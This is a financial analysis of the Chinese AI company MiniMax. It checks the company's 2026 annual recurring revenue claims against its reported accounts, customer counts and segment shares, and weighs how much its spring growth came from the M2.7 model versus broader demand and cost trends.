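MiniMax recorded revenue of $116.6 million for the first half of 2026. It did not publish separate accounts for the two quarters, but management said that second-quarter revenue was 81.8% higher than first-quarter revenue, according to Caijing's *MiniMax 8 月 ARR 超 8 亿美元，B 端收入占比已升至 80%* (2026). The first quarter was therefore $116.6 million divided by 2.818, or $41.4 million, which leaves $75.2 million for the second. In millions of dollars:

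| Period | Recognised revenue | Average per month | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 48.6 | 8.1 | 97 |
| January to March 2026 | 41.4 | 13.8 | 165 |
| April to June 2026 | 75.2 | 25.1 | 301 |

MiniMax's earlier ARR figures fit this table well. Huxiu's *从40亿到130亿美元，中国大模型这波增长，可能和你想得不一样* (2026) puts ARR at about $100 million in December, close to the average for the second half of 2025. The February figure of over $150 million is a little below the average for the first quarter. Whatever method the company used, it didn't inflate the figure either time.

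The second-quarter average of $301 million applies to the middle of the quarter, around 15 May, if sales rose steadily. By 28 May they would have been somewhat higher. To estimate how much higher, suppose first that sales doubled every two months, as MiniMax's statement suggests. The annual rate $t$ months after 1 April is then

$$R(t)=R_0\cdot 2^{t/2}$$

where $R_0$ is the rate on 1 April. Revenue for the quarter is the sum of this rate over three months, divided by 12 because the rate is annual:

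$$\frac{R_0}{12}\int_0^3 2^{t/2}\,dt=\frac{R_0}{12}\cdot\frac{2}{\ln 2}\left(2^{1.5}-1\right)\approx 0.44\,R_0$$

Setting this equal to $75.2 million gives an annual rate of about $171 million on 1 April. On 28 May, when $t$ is about 1.9, the rate is about $330 million.

Other patterns of growth could have produced the same quarterly total. This table compares four of them, again in millions of dollars a year:

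| Pattern of sales | 1 April | 28 May | 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two months | 171 | 330 | 484 |
| Constant percentage growth from 200 | 200 | 325 | 431 |
| Constant dollar growth from 200 | 200 | 328 | 402 |
| No growth until June, then a sudden doubling | 226 | 226 | 451 |

The first three patterns start and end at different levels but give almost the same result for late May. They all have the same average, because each must add up to the quarterly total, and 28 May is close enough to the middle of the quarter that the shape of the curve makes little difference.

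The last pattern is extreme, but a milder version is possible. If the run rate was $200 million on 1 April and rose evenly to just under $300 million by 28 May, it would have had to average about $390 million in June. M3's launch could have caused such a sharp jump. The accounts are therefore good evidence for a run rate of roughly $300 million to $330 million in late May, though they don't rule out a slightly lower one.

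### Whether ARR doubled in two months

If ARR was about $330 million on 28 May and had doubled since 28 March, it was about $165 million on 28 March. But $165 million was also the average for the first quarter. For both figures to be right, sales would have had to stay almost flat from January to March, then start doubling every two months.

Revenue more likely rose during the first quarter. If January and February both ran at $150 million a year, March must have averaged about $196 million to bring the quarter's average up to $165 million. If January was lower than February, as seems likely given December's rate of about $100 million, March must have been higher still.

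Doubling from $196 million would have taken ARR to about $390 million in late May, which is hard to reconcile with the second-quarter accounts. Even if ARR had grown steadily to that level by 28 May and then stopped growing, revenue for the quarter would have been about $82 million, 9% more than MiniMax recorded. An increase of about 70% in two months, from around $200 million, fits the accounts better than one of more than 100%.

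MiniMax could still have measured a true doubling if it compared a strong week in May with an ordinary week in March, or perhaps if it excluded one-off work from ARR. For example, if a customer had accepted a $4 million custom project in March, that project would account for $48 million of the month's annual rate. Excluding it would lower the March rate from $196 million to $148 million, and ARR could then have more than doubled by late May, consistent with the accounts. MiniMax has not published monthly revenue, so outsiders cannot tell whether something like this happened.

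MiniMax may instead have been comparing April, its last complete month at the time, with February. An April run rate of $300 million means $25 million of revenue for the month, leaving $50.2 million for May and June together, or about $25 million each. Sales would then have stopped growing after April, which is hard to believe of a company that reported a much higher run rate in August.

The same check casts doubt on some outside estimates. Sacra, a research firm that estimates companies' revenue, puts MiniMax's annualized revenue at $400 million by April. If that was the rate for the month, April brought in $33.3 million, and May and June averaged only $21 million, 37% less. Huxiu gives a range of $300 million to $430 million for April and May. The lower end fits the accounts, but sales could have reached the upper end only if they surged very late in May.

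### From $300 million to $800 million

On the results call of 26 August, Yan Junjie said that ARR had passed $800 million that month. That is about $66.7 million a month, while reported revenue averaged $19.4 million a month in the first half. Huxiu uses this 3.4-fold difference to illustrate how far a run rate can exceed reported revenue. 奇点湃 puts the gap at nearly sevenfold, but it compares a full year's rate with six months of revenue.

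Even the 3.4-fold figure overstates the gap, because the first-half average is centred on the end of March, more than four months before the August week. On any of the growth patterns above, sales were running at $400 million to $484 million a year by the end of June. Reaching $800 million by mid-August would require an increase of 65% to 100% in six or seven weeks.

This growth is very fast, but not much faster than in the spring. If sales doubled every two months from April, the same rate would bring them to about $814 million in mid-August. The two patterns that start from $200 million require growth to accelerate after June, and Caijing reports that MiniMax says it did. Token use in July was 20 times the January level, and the company credits M3 with attracting new customers and leading existing ones to use its models for more tasks. Such growth is also less surprising given that Z.ai's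 API run rate went from about $250 million in March to nearly $1 billion in July, doubling every two months.

A constant growth rate from February to August does not fit the reported revenue so well. The run rate would have to grow about 32% a month to rise from $150 million in mid-February to $800 million in mid-August. At that rate, MiniMax would have recorded about $89 million in the second quarter, $14 million more than it did, but less than $39 million in the first quarter, nearly $3 million below the recorded figure. Slower growth in the second quarter followed by faster growth in the summer would explain the difference.

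Sales that MiniMax had made but not yet recognised as revenue might explain some of it too. MiniMax records payments for services it still has to provide, such as the unused months of a yearly subscription, as contract liabilities. These rose from $7.5 million at the end of December to $18.3 million at the end of June. If ARR counts sales when customers pay, up to $10.7 million of the first half's sales would have appeared in ARR but not yet in revenue.

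If the whole increase came in the second quarter, it would cover about three-quarters of the $14 million gap. If it was spread in proportion to revenue, about $7 million fell in that quarter, enough to cover half the gap. But prepayments can't explain the August figure, because all the contract liabilities at the end of June came to less than two weeks of sales at the August rate. Either MiniMax grew quickly after June or the August week was far from typical.

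The week may have been somewhat better than usual. MiniMax had released the weights of its H3 video model a little over three weeks before the call, and people downloaded them more than 24 million times. The downloads were free, but Caijing reports that use of MiniMax's own paid H3 service also grew quickly. Some of those customers may have been trying out a new product, and there is no way to tell from a one-week figure how many stayed.

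### Whether customers paid

Recognised revenue is firmer than ARR, but it includes bills that customers haven't paid. MiniMax's trade receivables, the money customers owed it, rose from $10.7 million to $39.1 million in the first half. 奇点湃 sees this 265% increase as an early sign of risk from selling more to businesses on credit.

Most of the increase in receivables is in line with the growth in sales. Receivables equalled 1.3 months of average second-half revenue at the end of December and 1.6 months of average second-quarter revenue at the end of June, though June sales were above that quarterly average. Some unpaid bills are normal for a company that bills some customers after they have used the service. MiniMax also recorded a $1.1 million loss on financial assets such as unpaid bills, a small amount relative to its revenue.

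The balance sheet also suggests that customers paid MiniMax roughly $99 million in cash over the six months. This estimate adds the $10.7 million increase in prepayments to the $116.6 million of revenue and subtracts the $28.4 million increase in unpaid bills, ignoring taxes and write-offs. It would be more than the revenue MiniMax recognised in all of 2025.

### Forecasts for 2026

Analysts had expected much slower growth. On 22 April, their average forecast for MiniMax's 2026 revenue was $219 million, according to Jain (2026). MiniMax recorded more than half of that by the end of June, leaving $102 million to reach the forecast. If revenue in each of the remaining two quarters matched the second quarter's, MiniMax would bring in another $150 million.

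The forecast was most clearly wrong about the Open Platform. Analysts expected it to bring in $96 million over the year, but it had already brought in $73.9 million by June.

The August ARR implies a much higher total. If MiniMax kept selling at an annual rate of $800 million from mid-August to the end of December, it would earn $300 million in that period. Adding the first half and a little under $80 million for July and early August gives nearly $500 million for 2026, more than twice the April forecast. If a more typical rate for August was $640 million, the total would be about $420 million.

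Brokers had expected an August ARR of about $600 million, according to Huang. 奇点湃 reports that Goldman Sachs forecast $1 billion for the end of the year and that MiniMax's management was confident of reaching it. To get there from $800 million in mid-August, ARR would need to grow only about 5% a month, compared with roughly 30% to 40% a month in the second quarter. Management may have set an easy target, or it may have doubted that the August pace would last.

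Price cuts could reduce MiniMax's ARR. Yan said that M3.1, the next version of the language model, should cost about a third as much to run as M3 did at launch, and that MiniMax would lower its prices as a result, according to 第一财经. If it halved its prices, customers would have to use twice as many tokens to keep ARR from API sales at the same level. Yan expected them to use more, and told analysts that better models would continue to drive ARR, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *稀宇科技:未來ARR增長續由模型能力提升推動*.

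In mid-October, Sacra was still using the August figure. Sacra put MiniMax's market value at about $8.2 billion, or 10 times its ARR, compared with about 50 times for Moonshot and 75 times for DeepSeek in private funding rounds. The low multiple suggests investors were cautious about how long MiniMax's sales would last or how profitable they would be, although public and private valuations are not strictly comparable.

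The accounts for the second half of 2026 will be a much better test of the August figure than any calculation from the first half. If the $800 million rate lasted, MiniMax should report about $380 million in revenue for those six months. Revenue below $250 million would mean sales fell well short of that rate for most of the autumn.

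## Who the million customers are and how revenue divides

MiniMax's million customers are probably all the accounts that have ever used its API, whether or not they paid. In the first nine months of 2025, the latest period for which the company has published details, only about 2% of them had used $50 worth of API calls. Yun's statement that revenue came about equally from businesses and consumers fits the first quarter of 2026 better than the second. By late May, businesses probably accounted for about 70% of revenue.

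### What MiniMax counts as a customer

In its listing document, MiniMax defines a customer of the Open Platform as any registered account that has made an API call, so someone who sent one test request in 2023 and never came back still counts. Opening an account takes only basic contact details, such as an email address and a nickname, so the company said it could not reliably tell businesses from individual developers. The roughly two million "enterprise developers" that Caixin Global reported MiniMax had in August presumably included students and hobbyists.

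The number of accounts can also differ from the number of organisations. If 50 programmers at one firm each register, they may count as 50 customers, but a marketplace that passes on requests from thousands of developers may count as one. People who download M2.7 and run it on their own chips don't count as customers.

MiniMax's customer count is cumulative. The company had 42,000 customers at the end of 2024, gained 90,000 over the next nine months, and then counted exactly 132,000, without subtracting people who had stopped using the platform. Its annual report said it had "cumulatively served" 214,000 by the end of 2025.

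The million customers MiniMax claimed in May were almost certainly a cumulative count, although Yun said in the television interview that they "are using our models right now". MiniMax described the million as a fivefold increase, and five times its earlier cumulative count of 214,000 is 1.07 million. The figure it reported in August was almost certainly cumulative too: over two million customers, ten times the number at the end of 2025, according to Caijing. MiniMax's *Company Profile* (2026) uses more accurate wording, that the company has served more than two million enterprises and developers "to date".

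| Date | Customers | New accounts per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 42,000 | |
| End of September 2025 | 132,000 | 330 |
| End of 2025 | 214,000 | 890 |
| 28 May 2026 | Over 1 million | About 5,300 |
| 26 August 2026 | Over 2 million | About 11,100 |

Jiemian reported the fivefold rise in customers alongside the doubling of ARR, but the rise in customers took six months and the doubling took two. At a steady pace, the number of customers would have grown 71% every two months. ARR roughly tripled between December and late May, so customer numbers grew faster than ARR over the longer period.

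### How many customers pay

Before its listing, MiniMax published figures that are much more useful than the total:

| | 2023 | 2024 | January to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers at the end of the period | 13,000 | 42,000 | 132,000 |
| Active in an average month | 4,000 | 5,000 | 16,000 |
| Paying customers | 100 | 700 | 2,500 |
| Open Platform revenue per paying customer | $27,020 | $12,454 | $6,167 |

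A "paying" customer here is one that used at least $50 worth of API calls during the period, so some of the others will have paid smaller amounts. The averages in the last row slightly overstate API spending per paying customer, because MiniMax divided all Open Platform revenue, including custom projects, by the number of paying customers.

If the proportions of September 2025 still applied in May, about 120,000 of the million customers would have been active in a given month and 19,000 would have been paying. Those proportions may well have changed. The Token Plan's $10 monthly subscription probably turned some casual users into paying ones, but many of the 5,300 accounts that joined each day may have tried the models once and left. MiniMax's interim results do not update the proportions.

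### What the average customer spends

Half of $300 million, divided among a million customers, is $150 a year each, or $12.50 a month. That is a little more than the price of the cheapest Token Plan, and at M2.7's API prices it would pay for about 43 of the coding sessions costed earlier. An individual programmer might spend that much, but a company running M2.7 in its own product would normally spend far more.

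However, few customers are likely to spend close to the average. If only 19,000 were paying, they would have spent about $7,900 each. Or suppose that 100 accounts spend $500,000 a year each, another 20,000 spend $3,000 each, and the rest spend about $40 each. The total is still about $150 million and the average still about $150, but 100 customers bring in a third of the money. MiniMax would then lose less revenue if 900,000 small accounts left than if the 100 largest did.

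MiniMax attributed the fall in revenue per paying customer to its expansion from its first, high-spending enterprise clients to smaller ones. The figures support this. Between 2024 and the first nine months of 2025, the number of paying customers more than tripled while average revenue per customer halved. MiniMax noted that having more small customers makes it less dependent on any one of them. The shift also makes the customer count a poor guide to revenue.

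### The largest customers

MiniMax's five largest customers accounted for 18.7% of its revenue in 2025 ($14.8 million), down from 44.1% in 2024. The largest paid $9.9 million, and the other four paid an average of about $1.2 million. That average is about 10,000 times the Open Platform's 2025 revenue per counted customer, which was $121.

MiniMax's largest customer in 2024 may have been an advertising platform rather than a buyer of AI models. That customer paid $9.4 million, more than the Open Platform's entire revenue of $8.7 million, so at least some of the money must have come through the consumer apps. The most likely source is advertising, which brought in $14.6 million through Talkie and Xingye that year, according to MiniMax's *Financial Information*. MiniMax sells this advertising through a mediation platform, a service that fills an app's advertising space from several networks.

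It is unclear how much the Open Platform depends on a few buyers. If the largest customer in 2025 was also an advertising business, the next four accounted for at most 19% of Open Platform revenue, which would be a fairly healthy spread for a young business. If all five were buying models, they accounted for 57%, which would make its revenue vulnerable to one or two cancellations.

Alibaba, though a well-known customer, bought only about $233,000 of API services in the first nine months of 2025, or 1.5% of Open Platform revenue.

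MiniMax has not published how much of its 2026 revenue comes from its largest customers. The rise in unpaid bills owed to MiniMax by June suggests that larger buyers may have become more important, since they more often buy on credit. But this is weak evidence, because app stores and advertising platforms can also owe MiniMax money.

### How the business share grew

MiniMax's filings give revenue for the two segments over several periods, and subtracting one from another gives the last two quarters of 2025. In millions of dollars:

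| Period | AI-native products | Open Platform and enterprise services | Open Platform share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 78% |
| 2024 | 21.8 | 8.7 | 29% |
| 2025 | 53.1 | 26.0 | 33% |
| January to June 2025 | 21.2 | 9.2 | 30% |
| July to September 2025 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 27% |
| October to December 2025 | 15.1 | 10.5 | 41% |
| January to June 2026 | 42.6 | 73.9 | 63% |
| August 2026, as ARR | About 160 | About 640 | About 80% |

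Revenue from the consumer apps was 34% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while Open Platform revenue more than quadrupled.

Some of the new business was in China. In its interim results, MiniMax reported that revenue from the mainland rose by $37.2 million from a year earlier to $45.7 million, or 39% of the total, up from 28%. App revenue rose by only $21.4 million worldwide, so at least $15.8 million of the growth in China must have come from the Open Platform.

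### Whether revenue was evenly split in May

When the interviewer remarked that most of MiniMax's revenue came from consumer products, Yun replied that this was last year's figure and that "right now, it's almost like 50 enterprise and 50 consumers". The accounts make this hard to believe for the second quarter. Recognised revenue was $41.4 million in the first quarter and $75.2 million in the second, and the Open Platform brought in $73.9 million over the two. This table compares an even split in the second quarter with an even split in the first, in millions of dollars:

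| | Second quarter evenly split | First quarter evenly split |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter, apps | 5.0 | 20.7 |
| First quarter, Open Platform | 36.3 (88%) | 20.7 (50%) |
| Second quarter, apps | 37.6 | 22.0 |
| Second quarter, Open Platform | 37.6 (50%) | 53.2 (71%) |

Yun's even split probably refers to the first quarter, the latest one that had ended. In that case, the Open Platform's share rose steadily from 41% in late 2025 to 50% in the first quarter, 71% in the second and 80% by August. If the even split refers to the second quarter instead, the share jumped from 41% to 88%, fell back to 50%, then rose to 80%. App revenue would also have dropped by two-thirds in the first quarter and then grown more than sevenfold in the second.

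The Open Platform brought in 63.4% of revenue over the whole half, so a lower share in one quarter requires a higher share in the other. Even if "almost like 50" was a loose way of saying that businesses brought in 60% of second-quarter revenue, their first-quarter share would have been 70%, so it would still have had to fall and rise again.

Yun might have been right about May if business sales surged in June, after M3 came out, but the surge would have had to be implausibly large. If revenue was evenly split from January through May and grew as fast in the second quarter as MiniMax's ARR statement implies, the Open Platform would have had to bring in 96% of June's roughly $34 million in revenue while the company's apps were still growing.

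Alternatively, Yun may have divided revenue by type of buyer, whereas the accounts divide it by product. MiniMax attributes the Open Platform's growth partly to "paying individual users" and the Token Plan, so a hobbyist's $10 subscription evidently counts as Open Platform revenue. If Yun counted these users as consumers, an even split could be correct. But if the Open Platform brought in about $53 million in the second quarter, an even split would require $15.6 million of it, or 29%, to have come from individuals.

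Subscriptions alone probably didn't bring in that much. MiniMax recognised $34.1 million of its first-half revenue gradually, as it does with subscriptions. A year earlier, the revenue it recognised this way equalled 58% of app revenue. If app subscriptions were still 58% of app revenue in 2026, they came to $24.6 million, leaving $9.5 million for the Token Plan over the six months. Individuals' pay-as-you-go token purchases could have made up the difference. However, MiniMax had said it could not reliably tell developers from businesses, so it would have struggled to calculate such a split.

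The August figures also suggest that the company normally divides revenue by segment. Caijing puts the business share a year earlier at about 30%, which matches the Open Platform's 30.3% in the first half of 2025. The 80% in August therefore probably includes individuals' subscriptions as well as sales to companies.

Yun's answer understated the move towards business customers. With a 70% share, the Open Platform's run rate in late May was about $210 million, or $210 per counted customer instead of $150. The same calculation gives $197 for the last quarter of 2025, so revenue per account hardly changed while the number of accounts grew fivefold. By August, revenue per account had risen to about $320, though that figure depends on a single week of sales. Caijing reports that agents were rapidly increasing the number of tokens each user consumed, which would help explain the rise.

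### What an outsider should ask for

MiniMax could settle most of these questions with a few more figures, some of which it published before its listing:

- The number of accounts that paid at least $50 in the latest quarter, and how many were active each month. It would help to list Token Plan subscribers separately, since a $10 subscriber and a company running M2.7 in its product are very different customers.
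- Retention, meaning how many customers stay and how much they go on to spend. If 1,000 accounts spent $100,000 in March, and 700 of them were still paying in June and spent $130,000, customer retention would be 70% and revenue retention 130%. Both figures are necessary, because a few fast-growing accounts can hide the departure of many small ones.
- The share of Open Platform revenue that comes from its largest customer and its ten largest. The annual report gives concentration only for the whole company, where a large advertising customer could be mixed in with buyers of AI models.
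- Revenue for each segment by quarter, which would show directly whether Yun's even split was out of date.

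## How much of the growth M2.7 caused

M2.7 probably helped MiniMax keep growing in spring 2026, but the public evidence doesn't show that it caused most of the growth. Sales were already rising quickly before the launch, and demand for cheap models was growing across the market. MiniMax may still have needed M2.7, because without a new model it could have lost customers to rivals.

### The case for M2.7

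Press reports in late May credited the doubling of ARR to users drawn by M2.7, but MiniMax's statement, as Jiemian reported it, did not attribute the growth to any particular model.

The timing is consistent with M2.7 contributing to the growth. The model went on sale on 18 March, about ten days before the start of the two months that MiniMax described, and was the company's newest language model throughout that period.

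Customers also had good reason to want M2.7, which was much better than M2.5 at office and agent work and had the same basic prices per token. In its launch post, MiniMax reported a score of 62.7% on MM Claw, a test it had built from common tasks for personal agents, and called this close to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Customers who found M2.7 good enough for a job could save a lot of money by using it instead of an Anthropic model. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's tokens cost on average about 17 times as much as MiniMax's on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many companies' models.

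The growth also came mainly from the Open Platform, whose revenue includes most sales of M2.7. If Yun's even split between businesses and consumers refers to the first quarter, Open Platform revenue rose by about $32 million in the second quarter, while app revenue rose by only about $1 million.

MiniMax's management believes better models drive sales. Yun made this argument in the May interview, and in August the company called model capability the core driver of ARR growth, according to Caijing. But by August the company was talking mainly about M3, and most AI companies would say the same about a successful launch.

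Codesota found that among models with both usage data and benchmark scores, the higher-scoring ones tended to process fewer tokens. Much of this is because the best models cost far more, so a better model at the same price could still attract more use.

### Growth before the launch

MiniMax was growing quickly before M2.7 was available. Daily token use on the M2 series in February was more than six times the December level, and ARR rose from about $100 million to $150 million over the same two months. M2.5 can explain only part of this growth, because it came out on 12 February.

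ARR would have reached about $296 million on 28 May if it had kept growing by 50% every two months, or about $234 million if it had kept adding $25 million a month. The accounts suggest it was actually around $330 million. M2.7 and everything else that changed after February therefore added roughly $34 million to $96 million beyond the earlier trend.

This comparison is rough because it relies on two rounded ARR figures. It could also understate M2.7's effect, since MiniMax's ARR might have fallen below both trend lines with only M2.5 to sell. Rivals were releasing models every few weeks, and Tunguz notes that the leader among open models kept changing.

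### What happened on OpenRouter

OpenRouter publishes the number of tokens each model processes, which makes it possible to see whether M2.7 brought in new use or replaced M2.5. The February and April figures below come mainly from OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings*, and CGTN (2026) reported the one for the end of February. The June figures come from two newspaper reports, 宋 (2026), in *中国AI大模型调用量连续六周超美国，全球前五中占四席*, and 宋 (2026), in *18.42万亿Token！中国AI大模型周调用量连续七周领跑*. All are in trillions of tokens a week:

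| Week | Newest model | Other MiniMax models | MiniMax total |
|---|---|---|---|
| To about 22 February | M2.5: 2.83 | Not listed | At least 2.83 |
| End of February | M2.5: 1.7 | Not listed | At least 1.7 |
| To about 1 April | M2.7: 1.32 | M2.5: 0.77 | At least 2.09 |
| 1–7 June | M3: 2.50 | 0.55 | 3.05 |
| 8–14 June | M3: 4.32 | 0.36 | 4.68 |

Two weeks after M2.7's launch, M2.7 and M2.5 together processed about a quarter fewer tokens than M2.5 alone had in its best week of February. M2.5 had been the most-used model on OpenRouter that month, according to KrASIA's *MiniMax, Moonshot lead AI usage*, but M2.7 did not regain the top position.

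Much of M2.7's early use seems to have come from people who were already using M2.5. In the week to about 1 April, OpenRouter recorded a change of 82% for M2.7 and 34% for M2.5. The page doesn't show whether these were rises or falls, but M2.7 was two weeks old and had almost certainly gained users, and M2.5 had slipped to ninth place. If M2.7's use rose and M2.5's fell, M2.7 gained about 0.6 trillion tokens, M2.5 lost 0.4 trillion, and their combined total grew by about 11%, roughly the same rate as OpenRouter's overall traffic in late March.

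MiniMax's models accounted for 9.5% of the tokens on OpenRouter in the four weeks to mid-April, by Codesota's count, and about 8.4% in the first week of June, even with the newly released M3 included. Use of its models grew roughly as fast as OpenRouter overall, so MiniMax didn't gain share from its competitors there.

But OpenRouter is a small part of MiniMax's business. Its rankings exclude requests that customers send directly to a model's developer, and OpenRouter warns that token counts don't measure spending. In a sample of M2.7's traffic from about 2 April, OpenRouter counted 76 input tokens for every output token. With that mix, M2.7's 1.32 trillion tokens a week would cost customers about $21 million a year at list prices without caching. At the average price per token calculated earlier for a coding session with caching, they would cost less than $6 million a year. MiniMax's total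 sales were running at around $200 million a year, so its direct customers could have behaved quite differently from OpenRouter's users, and the rankings wouldn't show it.

### OpenClaw and the demand for cheap models

Some of the new demand came from OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people instruct through messaging apps. It can run commands, browse the web, and manage files and email. It came out in late 2025 and became very popular in early 2026, especially in China.

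OpenClaw uses far more tokens than a chatbot. It checks for work every 30 minutes and carries out long chains of tasks, according to Tech Buzz China Insider. China Innovation Watch cites a figure that a heavy user can use 50 million tokens a day. At the coding session's average of about $0.08 per million tokens, that would cost roughly $4 a day on M2.7. If 100,000 people used it that heavily and paid by the token, they would spend about $150 million a year, as much as MiniMax's ARR in February. Most users must use much less, but a fairly small group could still add a lot of revenue.

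OpenClaw added support for MiniMax's models at the end of January, according to The Star's *‘Value for money’* (2026). This was before either M2.5 or M2.7 came out. At its peak, OpenClaw accounted for about 20% of token use, according to Li in *China LLM usage tops US for fourth week*. In early April it was still OpenRouter's largest app, with nearly three times as many tokens as the next largest, Kilo Code.

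By early March, MiniMax had also launched MaxClaw, which runs OpenClaw in the cloud for MiniMax Agent subscribers. MaxClaw uses MiniMax's models by default, according to GMT8 Press' *The “Lobster” Era Brings A Boon For Large Model Companies*. Its customers would therefore have started using M2.7 or its successors without having to choose them.

OpenClaw's effect is hard to separate from M2.7's. OpenClaw created demand for cheap models that could use tools, and M2.7's improvements helped MiniMax compete for it. But OpenClaw's users had other options. In the last full week of March, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro processed 3.96 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, three times as many as M2.7. StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, which was free, also processed more than M2.7.

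### How fast the rest of the market grew

OpenRouter's overall traffic rose 40%, from 22.7 trillion tokens in the week of 23–29 March to about 31.8 trillion in the last week of May. These dates almost exactly match the two months in MiniMax's statement, when the accounts suggest its ARR rose from about $196 million to $330 million. If ARR had grown only as fast as OpenRouter's traffic, it would have reached about $275 million. By this measure, general growth in demand could account for nearly 60% of the $134 million increase, though revenue and tokens don't necessarily rise together.

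Demand was also growing quickly outside OpenRouter. Volcengine, ByteDance's cloud business, reported that daily calls to its models had risen by more than 60% in under two months, according to Li. China's data regulator said the country was processing 140 trillion tokens a day by March 2026, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024 (Fortune, 2026), a doubling about every two and a half months.

The closest comparison is Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, which sells models to much the same customers and listed in Hong Kong in the same month as MiniMax. Its API run rate doubled about every two months between March and July, the same pace MiniMax claimed for the spring. Z.ai raised its prices during this period, which must account for some of the increase.

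Moonshot was growing too. According to weijinresearch's *China is Devouring OpenClaw Raw*, Moonshot's income in the weeks after the Spring Festival in mid-February reportedly exceeded its revenue for all of 2025. Sacra estimates that Moonshot's annualized revenue reached $1 billion in August and that DeepSeek's reached the same level in September. These figures don't show how fast either company grew in the spring, and Moonshot's came after it released its Kimi K3 model in July.

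DeepSeek's usage on OpenRouter grew much faster than MiniMax's that spring. DeepSeek's models averaged 1.2 trillion tokens a week in the four weeks to mid-April and processed 6.75 trillion in the first week of June, more than five times as many. MiniMax's weekly total rose by about 70% between the same periods. DeepSeek had released its V4 models, and its growth suggests how much usage can increase when a new model is popular.

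None of these companies had M2.7, so its release can't explain why so many of them grew at once. MiniMax would probably have grown substantially in the spring with any competitive, low-priced model.

### Subscriptions, hosting and video

MiniMax was also selling more subscriptions. By the rough estimate in the previous section, the Token Plan brought in about $9.5 million in the first half of 2026. Even if all of that came in the second quarter, it would equal $38 million a year, just over a quarter of the $134 million increase in ARR. Some people will have subscribed to use M2.7, but others may have wanted the speech and video allowances.

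The stricter licence could have raised MiniMax's revenue without any increase in use. Customers who used M2.5 through another host paid that host. M2.7 was at first available only from MiniMax, as Artificial Analysis noted a week after the launch, so the same customers had to buy it from MiniMax, directly or through a marketplace. OpenRouter later listed five providers for M2.7, including MiniMax, compared with eight for M2.5.

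This effect must have been small on OpenRouter. Even if every M2.7 user there had previously used M2.5 through another host, MiniMax would have gained at most the $21 million a year calculated above. It could also have won back customers who had bought directly from other hosts, but nobody has published figures for them.

Video and speech are less likely explanations for a sudden rise in spring. MiniMax had released Hailuo 2.3 and Speech 2.6 in 2025, and its next major video model, H3, didn't come out until summer. Revenue from the consumer apps, including Hailuo AI, probably changed little between the first and second quarters. But businesses can also buy video and speech through the Open Platform, and Sacra notes that other companies' creative apps offer Hailuo's models. MiniMax doesn't publish separate revenue for these sales, so some of the Open Platform's growth may not have come from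 language models.

### Higher bills for the same work

M2.7 could also bring in more money from customers who did the same work as before. Its longer answers had raised the cost of running Artificial Analysis's test suite by 41%, to $176. If every customer's bill had risen by the same percentage, MiniMax would have earned 41% more without any new users.

Suppose half of MiniMax's March sales, or $98 million a year, came from people paying by the token for M2.5, and all of them switched to M2.7. A 41% rise in their bills would add about $40 million to ARR, or 30% of the increase since March.

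Longer answers must have had a much smaller true effect. Many customers paid a fixed subscription, some bought video or custom work, and others stayed with M2.5 or had already switched in March. Customers with fixed budgets might also have cut back when their bills rose.

The test suite is also unlike most real use, in which agents mostly read. Output tokens made up about $104 of the suite's $176 bill, but only about a sixth of the cost of the coding session priced earlier. Writing 55% more in that session would raise its bill by about 9%. The 41% figure is therefore a rough upper limit on what longer answers could add, rather than a good estimate of their actual effect.

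The doubled price of cached input mattered more for customers who relied heavily on caching, since it alone made that session 54% more expensive. Although headline prices had stayed the same, some of the spring revenue growth may therefore have come from existing customers paying more per task.

### The arrival of M3

M3 came out just after MiniMax announced its ARR in May, so it can't explain that figure, but it affects every later one, including second-quarter revenue. If sales were doubling every two months, about $34 million of the quarter's $75.2 million came in June. Some of June's revenue still came from M2.7, but nobody outside MiniMax can tell how much.

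On OpenRouter, M3 replaced M2.7 within two weeks, accounting for 82% of MiniMax's tokens in its first week and 92% in its second. If customers had moved from M2.5 to M2.7 in a similar way, sales of M2.7 would include a lot of business that MiniMax already had.

M3 also raised MiniMax's total use much more clearly than M2.7 had. Between M3's first and second weeks, MiniMax's token use rose by 53%, while OpenRouter's overall traffic rose by 23.5%. At the same stage after M2.7's launch, MiniMax's use had grown only about as fast as OpenRouter's traffic. MiniMax halved M3's prices at about the time of the 53% rise, which must have helped. M3's use fell by 13% the week after that rise, according to *18.81万亿Token！中国大模型周调用量连续八周领跑* (宋, 2026).

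By early September, the only MiniMax model in OpenRouter's top ten was a free version of M3, with 3.43 trillion tokens a week. Because that version is free, token counts alone can't explain the $800 million ARR that MiniMax reported for August, though heavy use may attract paying customers later. M2.7 explains even less of that figure, since most of its users on OpenRouter had left by mid-June.

### The figures that would settle the question

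MiniMax could settle much of the question of how much growth M2.7 caused by publishing monthly revenue for each model from January to June. If M2.7's revenue rose while M2.5's fell by nearly the same amount, customers were mostly switching. The figures would need to list video, speech and subscription sales separately.

MiniMax would also need to publish revenue grouped by the month customers first paid. Suppose M2.7 brought in $10 million in May, with $6 million from customers who had been spending $5 million a month on M2.5 and $4 million from new customers. MiniMax's monthly revenue would then have grown by $5 million, not $10 million. Some of that $5 million might have come without M2.7, because new OpenClaw users could have chosen M2.5.

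Customers who stayed on M2.5 would make a useful comparison group. If their spending rose by 40% from March to May and spending by those who switched rose by 60%, most of the increase probably came from a general rise in demand. The comparison would be imperfect, because the customers with the fastest-growing needs may have been the first to switch. MiniMax should already have the billing records for this comparison, because it charges different prices for different models.

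## Whether the growth covers its costs

MiniMax's growth did not come close to covering its costs in the first half of 2026. The company made a gross profit of $20.8 million and spent $296.9 million on research and development. Its overall gross margin was about half what it had been in late 2025, though Yun's claim that M2.7's margin was higher than the company's 25% for 2025 may be true.

### The fall in gross margin

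In the May interview, Yun said that MiniMax's gross margin had doubled to 25% in the past year and that M2.7's was higher still. In August, MiniMax reported a margin of 17.9% for the first half of 2026, up from 12.1% a year earlier. Subtracting the company's earlier results from its later ones shows what happened in between, in millions of dollars:

| Period | Revenue | Gross profit | Gross margin |
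|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 30.4 | 3.7 | 12.1% |
| July to September 2025 | 23.0 | 8.8 | 38.2% |
| October to December 2025 | 25.6 | 7.6 | 29.7% |
| January to June 2026 | 116.6 | 20.8 | 17.9% |

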